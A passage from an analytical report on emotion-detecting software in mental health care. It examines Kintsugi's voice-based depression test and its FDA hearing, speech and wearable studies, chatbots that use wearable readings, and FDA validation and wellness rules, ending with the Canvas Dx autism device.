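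Kintsugi had almost certainly not filed its De Novo submission by 6 November 2025, because the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) calls it "upcoming". Kintsugi's own slides mention a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests that the submission already existed. Chang's closing statement, *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, mentions neither a filing nor a refusal.

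Kintsugi probably never filed, since it closed only three months after the hearing with expensive work still to do, but no first-hand source from those months confirms this. There is no evidence that the FDA refused the device, so we can infer little from the closure about whether the test worked.

### Does an unreliable diagnosis limit the score?

At the hearing, Chang argued that the SCID-5 interview is "a little bit shaky". Chang put its kappa at 0.28 and said that even a perfect model would therefore reach only 75% sensitivity and specificity against it.

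Chang gave no source for the 0.28. It matches the figure for major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, where clinicians used their usual interviews. If the figure came from those trials, it does not apply to the SCID-5, which is structured partly to reduce this kind of disagreement.

Even so, the effect of such a low kappa can be worked out. Suppose two equally strict clinicians each diagnose depression in 200 of the same 1,000 patients. By chance alone they would agree on 40 of the 200, and with perfect agreement on all 200. A kappa of 0.28 puts them 28% of the way from 40 to 200, at about 85. Judged against the first clinician, the second has a sensitivity of 85 ÷ 200, or 42%. Neither clinician diagnoses 685 patients, so the specificity is 685 ÷ 800, or 86%. In general, if each diagnoses a share p of the patients:

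sensitivity = p + kappa × (1 − p)

specificity = 1 − p × (1 − kappa)

These scores are for a second clinician, who also makes mistakes. A perfect model would make none, so it would agree with each clinician more often than the clinicians agree with each other. If the clinicians' mistakes are independent and do not change the total number of diagnoses, the perfect model's kappa with either clinician is the square root of 0.28, or about 0.53.

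| Judged against one clinician | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Second clinician, 20% of patients depressed | 42% | 86% |
| Perfect model, 20% depressed | 62% | 91% |
| Second clinician, 50% depressed | 64% | 64% |
| Perfect model, 50% depressed | 76% | 76% |

So Chang's 75% is about right for a study in which half the participants are depressed, if the kappa is 0.28. If the SCID-5 had a kappa of 0.7, a perfect model would score about 92% in the same study.

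The figure is also not a true ceiling, because clinicians' mistakes may not be independent. If both clinicians tend to miss depression in men, a model that also misses it will agree with them more than a perfect model would. A model trained on such labels can learn to make the same mistake.

A score of 75% could come from a perfect model tested against unreliable labels or a mediocre model tested against good ones, so unreliable labels alone don't show why a model falls short of 100%. Developers could find out by improving the labels, for example by having two clinicians interview each participant and a third settle disagreements. Unreliable diagnoses by clinicians also don't explain the published results of about 71%, because the labels there were participants' own questionnaire scores.

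### A similar test on an insurer's phone calls

Ellipsis Health, another company, tested its speech model on real conversations. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,007 calls between members of Highmark Health, a large American insurer and care provider, and the case managers who help them get treatment. During each call, the case manager read the PHQ-9 aloud. Annotators marked that part for removal, and the model estimated the PHQ-8 score from the rest.

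Unlike Kintsugi's model, this one used both sound and words. Ellipsis adjusted it on 1,336 calls, then predicted the scores for 671 others without access to them, a stricter procedure than Mazur and colleagues describe. At the usual cut-off of 10, the AUROC was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. The estimates were off by about 4 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 24.

These figures are close to Kintsugi's, but Ellipsis, unlike Kintsugi, did not exclude a group of undetermined cases. However, its model had much more input, including the case manager's side of the transcript. A case manager who has just heard a list of severe symptoms may become gentler or start arranging therapy, and that reaction stays in the transcript even after the questionnaire is removed. As with Ellie's questions in DAIC-WOZ, training a version only on the case managers' words would show how much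 this affects the results.

Karlin and colleagues present only weak evidence for their claim that the model performed consistently across groups. They give an AUROC of exactly 0.81 for every age group, both sexes and every level of social vulnerability, even for a group of 51 people. Real results would vary, so these may be the overall figure repeated. The concordance correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, did vary, from 0.61 for the least socially vulnerable members to 0.44 for the most vulnerable. The researchers had no data on race.

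They also checked some of the labels by having therapists review 42 calls in which the model and the questionnaire differed by at least two levels of severity. The therapists knew neither result and listened to the rest of the conversation. Their ratings agreed with the model's twice as often as with the questionnaire's. This is some evidence that people understate or overstate their symptoms on questionnaires. But the therapists and the model relied on the same conversation, so a depressed woman who sounded cheerful on the phone could have misled both, even if she answered the questionnaire honestly.

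### Is 65% of patients better than 4% of visits?

Chang's other main argument was that doctors screen few patients for depression. In the US, they do so in less than 4% of primary care visits. If Kintsugi's software ran at every visit and gave no result for 35% of patients, it would still give a result for the other 65%, which Chang described as a 15-fold increase in "real usable screening impact".

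That compares only how many people get a result, and leaves out accuracy and whether anyone benefits. It also compares a voice test that every clinic has adopted with a questionnaire that few clinics use. A fairer comparison starts with 1,000 visits by different patients, 100 of whom have major depression. The table assumes that, against a diagnosis, sensitivity and specificity are both 75% for the voice test and 85% for the PHQ-9. Kintsugi never published evidence that its test meets the 75% assumption.

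| | Patients with a result | Depressed patients flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 at 4% of visits | 40 | 3 | 5 |
| Voice test at every visit | 650 | 49 | 146 |
| PHQ-9 at every visit | 1,000 | 85 | 135 |

On these assumptions, the voice test would find many more depressed patients than doctors find by screening now, so Chang's point has some merit. But giving everyone the questionnaire would find even more, with fewer false alarms. Chang also wanted the 350 patients who got no answer from the voice test to fill in the questionnaire. If they did, the two tests together would flag about 79 patients who were depressed and 193 who were not. Clinics would then have to give the questionnaire to a third of their patients, and a clinic that can do that could probably give it to all of them.

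The best argument for a voice test over a questionnaire is that doctors don't have time for questionnaires. Chang pointed out that a primary care visit lasts 15 to 17 minutes, and in the Highmark calls the PHQ-9 took up nearly 20% of the conversation. But patients can fill in the PHQ-9 before an appointment, which takes little of the clinician's time. A voice test would be more useful for people who cannot or will not complete a form, but nobody has shown that it works for them.

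As an example of the software's benefit, Chang cited a therapy practice that used it over a few hundred visits and reported losing about half as many patients as before. Chang said this was because the owner could tell new patients how many sessions each therapist's patients usually needed before they felt better. There was no comparison group, and a practice could calculate the same averages from questionnaires.

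### The released model

When Kintsugi closed, it put its depression and anxiety model online for anyone to use. The accompanying description, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, is more cautious than the speech to the FDA's advisers. Chang had called the product "language-agnostic", but the released model is only for recordings of one person speaking English. It works best with at least 30 seconds of speech, and background noise may make it less accurate. Kintsugi kept the recordings private but released the model's scores alongside the questionnaire results, so outsiders can check the accuracy figures and choose their own cut-offs.

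There is no known independent test of the model's accuracy. *HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) uses the model's scores as one of several inputs to a system that estimates PHQ-8 scores from the E-DAIC interviews, so its results do not show how accurate the model is alone. A developer who made a smaller copy, *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, compared it with the original on 20 DAIC-WOZ recordings. Both versions gave the same severity level for every recording, which shows that the copy matches the original but not whether either is accurate. DAIC-WOZ includes questionnaire scores for those participants, so an outside team with access to the recordings could already run a small accuracy test of the original.

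### "Invisible to the patient"

Chang told the FDA's advisers that the software was "invisible to the patient". This could mean that it does not interrupt the conversation or that patients do not know about it. Chang's speech did not mention telling patients or asking their permission.

A questionnaire's purpose is fairly obvious, and a patient can refuse it or leave out a symptom. Some patients leave symptoms out deliberately, though developers usually treat such omissions as errors that a voice test could correct. A man who phones about his blood pressure may not want depression mentioned in records that his insurer can see, and if software analyses his voice without his knowledge, he can't choose to keep the depression private. He also can't explain that he sounds flat because he has a cold.

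Participants in Kintsugi's published study knew they were taking part in research, but the Highmark members had consented to recording "for quality and training purposes", and the company later used those recordings to test a depression detector. A review board classed this as quality improvement, and Highmark had the data de-identified, so the risk to members was small. But few people who hear that message at the start of a call would expect software to estimate how depressed they are.

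Chang presented the software as quality control that could show a practice's owner how quickly each therapist's patients improved. A therapist whose patients were more severely ill could look worse on that measure, and errors in the voice scores would make the comparison even less fair.

Now that the model is public, Kintsugi cannot control who uses it. Hart raised the possibility of employers or insurers running it on people's speech. Chang replied that the organisations most tempted to misuse it face the highest barriers to doing so, and that "the more realistic risk is underuse, not misuse". Those barriers would have to be legal or reputational, because the technical ones are low. A few lines of code can analyse a recording, and the smaller copy of the model is about 185 megabytes, small enough for a phone.

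To get proper consent, a clinic could tell patients about the analysis before the conversation starts, offer the questionnaire as an alternative, and let them see and dispute the result. Refusing could not put patients at a disadvantage. Some would refuse, so the voice test would then give a result for fewer than 65% of patients.

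## Digital therapy that adapts to the emotion it detects

Kintsugi's software was meant to send a signal to a clinician, who would decide how to respond. Other developers want software that detects a person's state, chooses and delivers a response itself, and then measures the state again to see whether the response worked.

Schlicher and colleagues sort emotion-detecting tools by how they use a reading. Passive tools only record it, for example in a mood diary. Reactive tools adjust to it, as when a chatbot adopts a gentler tone. Active tools are designed to change how the user feels, for instance by starting a relaxation exercise. A wrong reading does little harm in a mood diary, but it causes an active tool to treat someone for a feeling they do not have.

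### One turn of the loop

Suppose a woman's wristband starts a one-minute breathing exercise on her phone whenever it detects stress. Her pulse is just as fast on a day when she is looking forward to a concert as on a day when she is dreading a meeting.

| Step | Dreading a meeting | Excited about a concert |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The band reports stress | The band reports stress |
| Choose | The software picks a breathing exercise | The software picks the same exercise, though she has nothing to calm |
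| Deliver | She breathes slowly for a minute and feels better | The phone interrupts her with a message that she is stressed |
| Detect again | Her heart rate variability has risen, so the software records a success | Her heart rate variability has risen, so the software records a success |

The error in the last step is the hardest to notice, because slow breathing raises heart rate variability directly, whatever the person feels. The second reading therefore seems to confirm the first. If the software learns from its results, it will send her more breathing exercises when she is happy.

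The app can also miss distress. If a user is miserable but her wristband records a steady pulse, the app offers no exercise, and nothing in the recordings shows that she needed one. Asking her how she feels would catch both missed distress and false alarms, but the wristband is less useful if the app has to keep asking.

### Does the timing matter?

Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested almost exactly this kind of exercise. Participants wore a sensor that recorded the heart's electrical activity. On the first day, the software learned how each person's heart rate variability changed with movement. For the next three days, it sent a prompt when variability had been well below the expected level for 13 of the previous 28 minutes. The phone also sent prompts at random times. After each prompt, people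 rated their stress from 1 to 5, spent one minute breathing in for four seconds and out for six, and rated their stress again.

In the first study, of 60 healthy people, mostly students, average stress fell from 2.23 to 2.11. It fell about as much after random prompts as after prompts triggered by the sensor (P = .82 for the difference). Rumination, or repetitive negative thinking, showed the same pattern. In a second study, 50 people spent the minute focusing on either their breath or a nearby object. Stress again fell slightly, and neither the type of prompt nor the type of exercise made a significant difference. Neither study tested prompts without an exercise, so some of the fall may have come from answering the same questions twice in a few minutes.

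In the first study, heart rate variability rose about 13% more in the ten minutes after a sensor-triggered exercise than after a random one. It had started about 30% lower before the triggered exercises, so some of the rise could have been natural recovery. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues therefore looked at moments that met the trigger rule but produced no prompt, and found a smaller recovery. This supports a real effect, but the moments without a prompt were not chosen at random. The software sent no prompts for an hour after each trigger, so some of these moments probably came soon after an earlier exercise.

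The first study was also a weak test of detection because 40 of its 60 participants never received a triggered prompt, whereas all but six did in the second. Few participants were very stressed, and good timing might matter more for people who have panic attacks. In healthy young adults, though, a one-minute exercise reduced how stressed they felt about as much when it was prompted at random as when a sensor chose the moment.

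Each time the sensor detects stress, a better test would give the person an equal chance of getting the exercise or only the questions. The phone would do the same at random times. If the exercise outperformed the questions by more at the detected moments than at the random times, the timing would explain some of the benefit.

Timing might also help by getting people to do the exercises. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a four-week workplace study in which people completed more exercises when a sensor triggered the prompts than when the prompts followed a schedule, but their stress did not fall significantly more. A larger trial, *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses*, enrolled 213 people, but it compares timed exercises plus educational material with the material alone. If the first group does better, the exercises may have helped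 regardless of when they arrived.

### Virtual reality that adjusts to fear

In exposure therapy, a person faces something they fear until they learn they can cope with it. Virtual reality lets a therapist control the feared thing precisely, and self-guided versions need little or no input from one. Kritikos, Alevizopoulos and Koutsouris (2021), in *Personalized Virtual Reality Human-Computer Interaction for Psychiatric and Neurological Illnesses*, argue that a fixed scene may overwhelm one patient and leave another indifferent. They designed an environment that changes with the user's electrodermal activity. In a programme for fear of public speaking, the software might add people to a virtual audience while the speaker is calm and remove some when arousal rises.

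A wrong reading could work against the treatment, because avoidance relieves anxiety in the short term and so helps to keep it going. If a man's heart is racing because he is excited about his subject, and the software removes half of the virtual audience, he loses the chance to find out that he could manage a full lecture hall. Even when the reading is correct, someone still has to decide how much fear to allow, which is difficult because exposure is supposed to cause some.

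*A Predictive and Adaptive Virtual Exposure Framework for Spider Fear* notes that adaptive virtual exposure therapy has no standard signals or thresholds for adjusting a scene, and that few studies publish transparent algorithms. *Integrating Biosignals Measurement in Virtual Reality Environments for Anxiety Detection* proposes a formula for estimating anxiety during therapy, based on data from seven people exposed to virtual heights.

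*Augmenting self-guided virtual-reality exposure therapy for social anxiety with biofeedback* (Premkumar, Heym and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that is the closest thing to a direct test. Once a week for three weeks, 73 people with high social anxiety gave a 20-minute speech to a virtual audience. The researchers showed 38 of them signals of their own arousal, from a heart-rate wristband and an EEG headband, and asked them to lower it. The other 35 had the same therapy without the display. The software did not change the scene, so participants had to decide how to respond and do it themselves.

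This comparison isolates the effect of the feedback, which most trials in the field do not do. Both groups had less fear of public speaking by the end of treatment and less overall social anxiety a month later. The reported advantages of biofeedback were a steadier change in the EEG measure during the first session and a larger fall in self-rated arousal.

That second advantage is less useful than it sounds, because the questionnaire defined arousal as feeling vigorous, lively, energetic and alert, and measured anxiety separately. A nervous speaker might want to feel less panicked, but not necessarily less alert. People told to lower their arousal may also be more inclined to report that they did. Only 25 people in each group completed all three sessions, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

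Other researchers have planned similar comparisons. In *Virtual reality-based exposure with applied biofeedback for social anxiety disorder*, Ernst, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2021) set out to measure what real-time feedback adds for people diagnosed with social anxiety disorder. *Study protocol for a randomized clinical pilot trial investigating feasibility and efficacy* describes a trial for people who hear distressing voices. All participants will confront an avatar in virtual reality, and half will also receive feedback based on heart rate and its variability. The software will compare each reading with a 15-second baseline recorded on a virtual beach. At 75 beats a minute, the baseline would contain only about 19 heartbeats, so one misplaced beat could distort its measure of heart rate variability.

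Clinical use of emotion recognition for anxiety is still at an early stage. In *Affective Computing in Anxiety Disorders*, Moretti, Thompson and colleagues reviewed 38 papers and found ten that proposed something suited to clinical care. More than half of the papers were about post-traumatic stress disorder, and the reviewers concluded that the field needs more evidence of benefit, especially for other conditions.

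### Chatbots that infer a mood

There is stronger evidence that chatbots help people, but it is not about emotion detection. Schlicher and colleagues list randomised trials of two chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. They report that Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, and that Woebot did so within two weeks. The trials compared Therabot with a waiting list and Woebot with an e-book about depression. Either result could come from the CBT exercises, the daily routine or the company of a chatbot that replies.

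The review also includes Avatar Therapy, in which people with psychosis talk to a digital face that represents a voice they hear. A therapist guides the conversation and can notice distress, so the therapy's success is not evidence that software can detect distress.

Emotion detection is hard to isolate in a chatbot built on a language model because it is not a separate component. If a user types "I can't face work again", the model responds to the content and the feeling together. Researchers could still compare two versions that offer the same exercises, one prompted to adapt to the user's mood and the other to follow a fixed order. None of the chatbot evaluations in the review is described as making this comparison.

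The inferred mood may not be accurate enough to help, because language models often misjudged emotion from words alone in both the Ufonia calls and the study of social media posts. Newer models may do better, but the words "I'm fine" give any model little evidence of the speaker's mood.

Analysing voice adds information but also introduces new errors. Schlicher and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on healthy speakers did no better than chance on recordings from clinical groups until the researchers retrained them on a small amount of that data. In other work, background noise and echo lowered the share of emotions that models recognised by up to 20%. Some people with schizophrenia show almost no emotion in their face or voice but feel it as strongly as anyone, so a chatbot that relied on tone could misclassify their distress as calm.

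### Giving a language model the wearable's readings

Several recent systems give a chatbot data from a wearable in addition to the conversation. *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026), a University of Ottawa thesis, describes a prototype that estimates emotion from a smartwatch's pulse signal and stores the results. When the user writes a message, a coordinating program sends OpenAI's GPT-4o a summary of recent emotions, the user's personal and medical history, and relevant passages from a CBT textbook. GPT-4o then writes the reply.

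Al Ghoul compared four versions with 24 people, who each played one of three fictional characters: a student worried about exams, someone grieving for a friend, or someone with borderline personality disorder. Afterwards they rated each version from 1 to 5. Five psychotherapists and counsellors also rated transcripts from three of the participants.

| Version | Therapy-like conversation, users | Empathy, users | Overall, professionals |
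|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.25 | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| With instructions to act as a CBT therapist | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.82 |
| With instructions and the textbook | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.66 |
| With instructions, textbook, history and emotion records | 4.50 | 4.58 | 4.02 |

The largest gain came from the instructions, which need no sensor. The full version scored highest, but it added the history and the emotion records together, so it is unclear which one helped. A reply that used the history to mention a dead friend by name would seem more personal even without the emotion records.

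The study design may also have favoured the full version. Only that version asked for a username, so participants could tell it was personalised. For 16 of the 24 participants, it came last, right after GPT-4o alone, which almost any system would have improved on.

More importantly, the emotion records were invented to match each character's story, so the study tested the system as if its detector were always right. On new people, Al Ghoul's best models were about 70% accurate at telling high from low arousal, valence or relaxation. A real version would therefore give GPT-4o a wrong label about three times in ten. Al Ghoul could measure the harm from these errors by repeating the study with the same error rate in the records.

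Shimgekar and colleagues tested a chatbot, MEM-STRESS, that receives real data on sleep, heart rate, activity and recovery from an Oura ring. Before each conversation, software compares the previous day's readings with the user's own average, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini turns the differences into a cautious description. The chatbot then discusses a recent source of stress and suggests a coping skill. For four weeks, 30 adults used this version and another 30 used one that remembered only earlier conversations.

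On a stress questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, the average fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. Stress fell an estimated 2.3 points more over 12 sessions with the ring, but the 95% interval runs from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less, so the ring may have made no difference. The ring group also started with higher scores, which tend to fall on their own. Mood improved about equally during conversations with either version.

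This is close to the comparison that other chatbot studies lack, but the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. Participants answered different flyers, one of which advertised the chance to try a smart ring, and people who like gadgets may respond differently to a chatbot that uses one. The second group wore no ring, so any difference between the groups could come from wearing the ring and checking its app, from giving the chatbot the ring's data, or from both.

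The chatbot suggested TIPP, a body-calming skill that includes cold water and paced breathing, in 14.5% of sessions with the ring and 5.7% without it. About 44% of ring users praised how well the chatbot tailored its responses, compared with 14% of those without it. But the two groups rated the recommendations almost equally, and most people in both found the suggestions generic or repetitive. The ring data seem to have made the chatbot feel more personal without improving its advice.

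Another system, EmBot, starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress. *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) reports interviews with mental health experts about the design, but no test of whether it reduces stress. It is unclear how often such a system should start a conversation. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a small study of wearable-triggered chatbots in which only a fraction of the detected stress events needed any help.

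### A trial that would isolate the detection

Researchers could test what the readings add by giving everyone the same ring and chatbot and randomly assigning people to three groups.

| Group | Readings the chatbot receives |
|---|---|
| Real | The user's own |
| Borrowed | Another participant's |
| None | None |

A chatbot given another person's readings would still mention sleep and heart rate, and would seem just as scientific. If people did no better with their own readings than with someone else's, the benefit would come from the impression of being understood. Comparing someone else's readings with no readings would show how much that impression helps, or how much harm wrong readings do. Participants would have to agree in advance that some readings might not be their own, and researchers would have to exclude anyone at risk of a crisis.

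Such a trial would need to be much larger than the existing ones. With 30 people per group, Shimgekar and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for two nearly identical treatments. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with the same reliability would take about 175 people per group.

### When the reading and the user disagree

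The most serious worry is that software will miss a crisis. A suicidal person may have a steady pulse, and a chatbot that finds the pulse reassuring could respond too lightly to an alarming message. MEM-STRESS switches to crisis guidance when a user raises a safety concern such as self-harm, so its protection depends on what people write. The study did not really test this safeguard, because it excluded people with a mental health diagnosis or substantial distress, and researchers monitored the conversations. Shimgekar and colleagues want procedures for getting emergency help to be tested before such a system is used more widely. Until then, a safe rule would be to let worrying readings prompt an extra question, but never to dismiss a warning in the user's own words because the readings are calm.

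Less dramatic errors are common. Of the ring users who answered the final questionnaire, 48% reported sensor or tracking problems, such as runs recorded as swimming. One participant slept well and got a high sleep score from the ring, but the chatbot said the sleep had been bad. The language model introduced this error, so a more accurate ring would not have prevented it.

MEM-STRESS is instructed to prioritise the user's account when it conflicts with the data, and its developers recommend presenting a reading as "a question, not a verdict". In one conversation, the chatbot linked higher activity and lower recovery to stress, but the participant explained that they had spent the energy travelling with a partner. If the chatbot had stored that explanation with the reading, it could have avoided the same mistake after the next trip.

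Chen and Zhao, in *Beyond Detection*, would give users more power than this. Their "algorithmic veto" would let a person confirm, change or reject an inference before the system acts on it. The system would also keep working when someone withholds data. If the woman with the wristband turned off heart monitoring at work, for example, she could still open a breathing exercise herself. Chen and Zhao based the proposal on 24 earlier studies and describe it as a vocabulary for future research, not a validated design. Shimgekar and colleagues did not compare versions with and without a veto either.

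The user's veto also has limits, because someone with alexithymia may not know whether "stressed" is the right word, and a person who is becoming depressed may dismiss an accurate warning. Chen and Zhao propose treating neither the sensor nor the self-report as the truth, and showing users the disagreement to think about. That suits a question about last night's sleep, but in an emergency there may be no time for reflection, so rejecting a stress reading should not switch off the crisis guidance.

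A veto also helps little if people believe the software when it is wrong. One MEM-STRESS user wrote that "it made me understand why I was stressed", and another concluded that poor sleep drove their daily stress. They may be right, but a ring cannot establish what causes a person's stress. Among the WARN-D students, a watch's stress score was barely related to how stressed they felt. The chatbot's evidence can also be thin, because its software treats any change of 5% or more as a departure from normal. Sleeping seven hours instead of seven and a half would count.

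Some professionals in the Ottawa study thought wearable data could help clients notice what upsets them between sessions. Others feared that clients would feel measured instead of listened to, or that random fluctuations would distract from what they wanted to discuss. Several would consider recommending such a tool between sessions, mainly to practise skills already covered in therapy, but some would hesitate with higher-risk clients. One concern was that clients might see a recommended chatbot as an extension of their therapist and trust it as much.

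Developers could test whether that trust is deserved by adding known errors to the readings, with participants' consent, and counting how many people notice. They could then compare the messages "You were stressed at 3 p.m." and "Your pulse was faster than usual at 3 p.m. Do you know why?" If people correct more errors after the second message, its wording is a safeguard that is easy to add. If they accept the errors either way, a button for rejecting an inference will not protect them.

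## What regulators and the law require before clinical use

In the United States, a company can claim that its wristband helps people manage stress, and sell it without showing the FDA any evidence that it works. If the company claims that the same wristband helps diagnose an anxiety disorder, the FDA treats it as a medical device and expects clinical evidence. The European Union and Illinois ban some uses of emotion recognition, regardless of how accurate the software is.

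### Testing a wristband in four stages

Many developers of medical sensors plan their studies around the Digital Medicine Society's *Verification, Analytical Validation, and Clinical Validation (V3) framework*. Verification tests the sensor, analytical validation tests the algorithm that processes its data, and clinical validation tests whether the result provides useful information about the health of the intended patients. The framework does not cover clinical utility, so developers need a fourth stage to test whether using the product improves care.

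Suppose a company makes a wristband that it says detects anxiety in autistic adults. The band records pulse, skin conductance and movement, and sends an alert to the wearer's phone. The company could test it as follows.

| Stage | Study | Comparison | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 60 adults with a range of skin tones sit, walk and spend time in a warm room | The band against laboratory sensors worn at the same time | Heartbeats from chest electrodes, skin conductance from the fingers |
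| Analytical validation | 100 autistic adults whose data played no part in training rest, do mental arithmetic, climb stairs and drink coffee | The band's algorithm against a simple rule based on pulse | Periods of raised arousal that specialists mark on the laboratory recordings, using video to exclude exercise |
| Clinical validation | 200 other autistic adults wear the band for four weeks of ordinary life | The band against a model that knows only movement and time of day | The wearers' own reports of anxiety, several times a day |
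| Clinical utility | 450 autistic adults wear the band for three months, in three randomly assigned groups | Alerts when the band detects anxiety, alerts at random times, or no alerts | None, because the researchers compare outcomes such as anxiety and missed activities |

The company's claim is most likely to fail between the second and third stages. Analytical validation can show only that the algorithm detects bodily arousal, so a company that stopped there could truthfully advertise its product as an arousal detector but not as an anxiety detector.

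The participants must also resemble the company's future customers. If the company wants to sell the band to adults with an intellectual disability, alexithymia or a prescription for beta-blockers, the third study has to include them. Some of them will not be able to answer a questionnaire, so a carer who knows them well could rate their anxiety instead. The researchers should report those ratings separately, because a carer's rating describes the anxiety a person shows, which may differ from what the person feels.

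If the phone asks about anxiety only after an alert, researchers can learn how many alerts are right but not how much anxiety the band misses. Asking equally often at other times helps only if they then allow for how rare alerts are. For example, if the band gives an alert at 100 of every 2,000 moments, and the phone asks about all of those and 100 of the rest, alerts make up half of the moments sampled but only 5% of all moments.

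| | Times asked | Anxious when asked | All moments | Anxious moments, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| No alert | 100 | 10 | 1,900 | 190 |

The band detected 50 of the 60 anxious moments that wearers reported, a sensitivity of 83%. But moments without an alert were 19 times as common as moments with one, so the 10 missed moments represent about 190. That brings the total to about 240 anxious moments, and the real sensitivity is 50 ÷ 240, or 21%.

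In an earlier trial, healthy adults felt better after breathing exercises, and the improvement was about the same whether the exercises were randomly timed or triggered by a sensor. The last study therefore includes a group that gets random alerts. If the same happens in this study, the company could replace the sensor with a timer.

Bakker, Manyakov and colleagues (2025) propose adding usability validation to the framework, to check that a wide range of people can use a device properly. For this wristband, that study should come early, because four in ten minimally speaking patients could not tolerate a similar band for 15 minutes, and researchers cannot validate the sensor's measurements in people who will not wear it.

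### What FDA staff said in November 2025

At the same hearing where Kintsugi's chief executive spoke, FDA staff explained how they assess digital tools for mental health. The evidence a tool needs depends on its intended use, according to *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), slides from the head of the agency's neurodiagnostic devices team. The same wristband would therefore need different studies depending on what its maker says it is for.

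| Claim for the wristband | What the company would need to study |
|---|---|
| It measures how severe anxiety symptoms are | Accuracy, precision and stability over repeated measurements |
| It helps a doctor diagnose an anxiety disorder | How the result fits into existing methods of diagnosis, and how doctors would combine it with other information |
| It tracks symptoms over time | Whether it reliably detects clinically meaningful changes |

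For tracking claims, the slides say that companies "may provide" data on meaningful changes, which is softer than a formal requirement. It is hard to see what else could support such a claim, though, and providing these data would be difficult for many wearables. Suppose the band gives a weekly anxiety score from 0 to 100, and the score of someone whose anxiety is stable varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 8. The difference between two such weeks then has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11.3. A change has to exceed 1.96 × 11.3, or about 22 points, before random variation becomes an unlikely explanation, so the band will usually be unable to confirm a 10-point improvement that patients notice.

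Averaging eight weeks before a treatment and eight weeks after it would reduce the threshold to about 8 points, if the weekly errors are independent. The band could then detect a 10-point improvement, but the doctor would have to wait two months for the answer.

Gupta also asks companies to define "clinical truth", the method for deciding which patients have the condition. The choice is hard enough that it came up in three of Kintsugi's four meetings with the agency. A company that waits until after the study to choose could pick whichever method best matches its software's results.

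The risks are greater when a device's reading leads to treatment without a clinician's review. Gupta lists devices that diagnose patients without a doctor's interpretation, and others that assess symptoms instantly and adjust therapy in real time. Possible harms include the wrong treatment and an unnoticed crisis. For products that deliver therapy, the FDA also wants companies to consider suitable control groups, whether participants know which treatment they are getting, and how long a benefit takes to appear.

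### How a "general wellness" claim avoids review

Much of this applies only to medical devices. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* guidance (2026), which replaced a 2019 version in January, the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. A product qualifies if it is non-invasive, poses little risk and makes an accepted kind of claim, such as one about relaxation or stress management.

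| Claim | Likely status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| "Helps you relax and manage stress" | General wellness |
| "Tracks your sleep, work and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety" | General wellness |
| "Helps treat an anxiety disorder" | Medical device |
| "Diagnoses or treats autism" | Medical device |
| "Alerts your carer when your anxiety disorder needs treatment" | Medical device |

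Wellness products may estimate heart rate variability and relate it to stress or recovery, but they may not guide medical treatment, replace an authorised device or show unvalidated numbers that look like clinical measurements. A wellness app may suggest seeing a professional when a reading falls outside the usual range, as long as it does not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or keep monitoring the user to manage a condition.

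The maker of the imaginary wristband could therefore replace "detects anxiety in autistic adults" on the box with "helps you understand your stress" and start selling it with the same sensor and algorithm. At the November hearing, Isaiah John, founder of EKO LABS, described a broadly similar product that would use AI to show people in real time how their surroundings affect their bodies, aiming to raise awareness rather than diagnose.

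The FDA states in its guidance that inclusion does not establish that a product is safe or effective. A watch can qualify for exemption even if its stress score barely tracks how stressed people feel.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the hearing that the distinction between wellness and mental health products is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, defended the current approach, arguing that low-risk products like the company's chatbot, Ash, do not need new rules. Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Such a disclaimer is easy to add, but it depends on people in distress reading it and acting on it, and someone who turned to an app because they could not face a therapist may not do either.

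### Two authorised devices for diagnosing autism

Two companies have passed device review with software that helps doctors diagnose autism, but neither product infers what a child feels.

Canvas Dx comes from Cognoa, which also obtained breakthrough status for its autism treatment. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, trained analysts score the child's behaviour in the videos, and a doctor answers further questions. An algorithm combines the scores into "positive", "negative" or no answer. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports a test by Cognoa and its collaborators on children aged 18 to 72 months whose parents or doctors were worried about their development. COVID-19 disrupted the study, and 425 of the 711 enrolled children completed it. A specialist diagnosed each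 child, and at least one other specialist reviewed the diagnosis without knowing the software's result.

| Canvas Dx result | Autistic | Another developmental or behavioural condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| No answer | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

The device produced a positive or negative result for 135 children, or 31.8%. Of these results, 81% of the positives and 98% of the negatives matched the specialists' conclusions. A parent deciding whether to use the device needs to know both its sensitivity among children who received a result, which was 98.4%, and the share of all autistic children it identified, which was only 51.6% (63 of 122).

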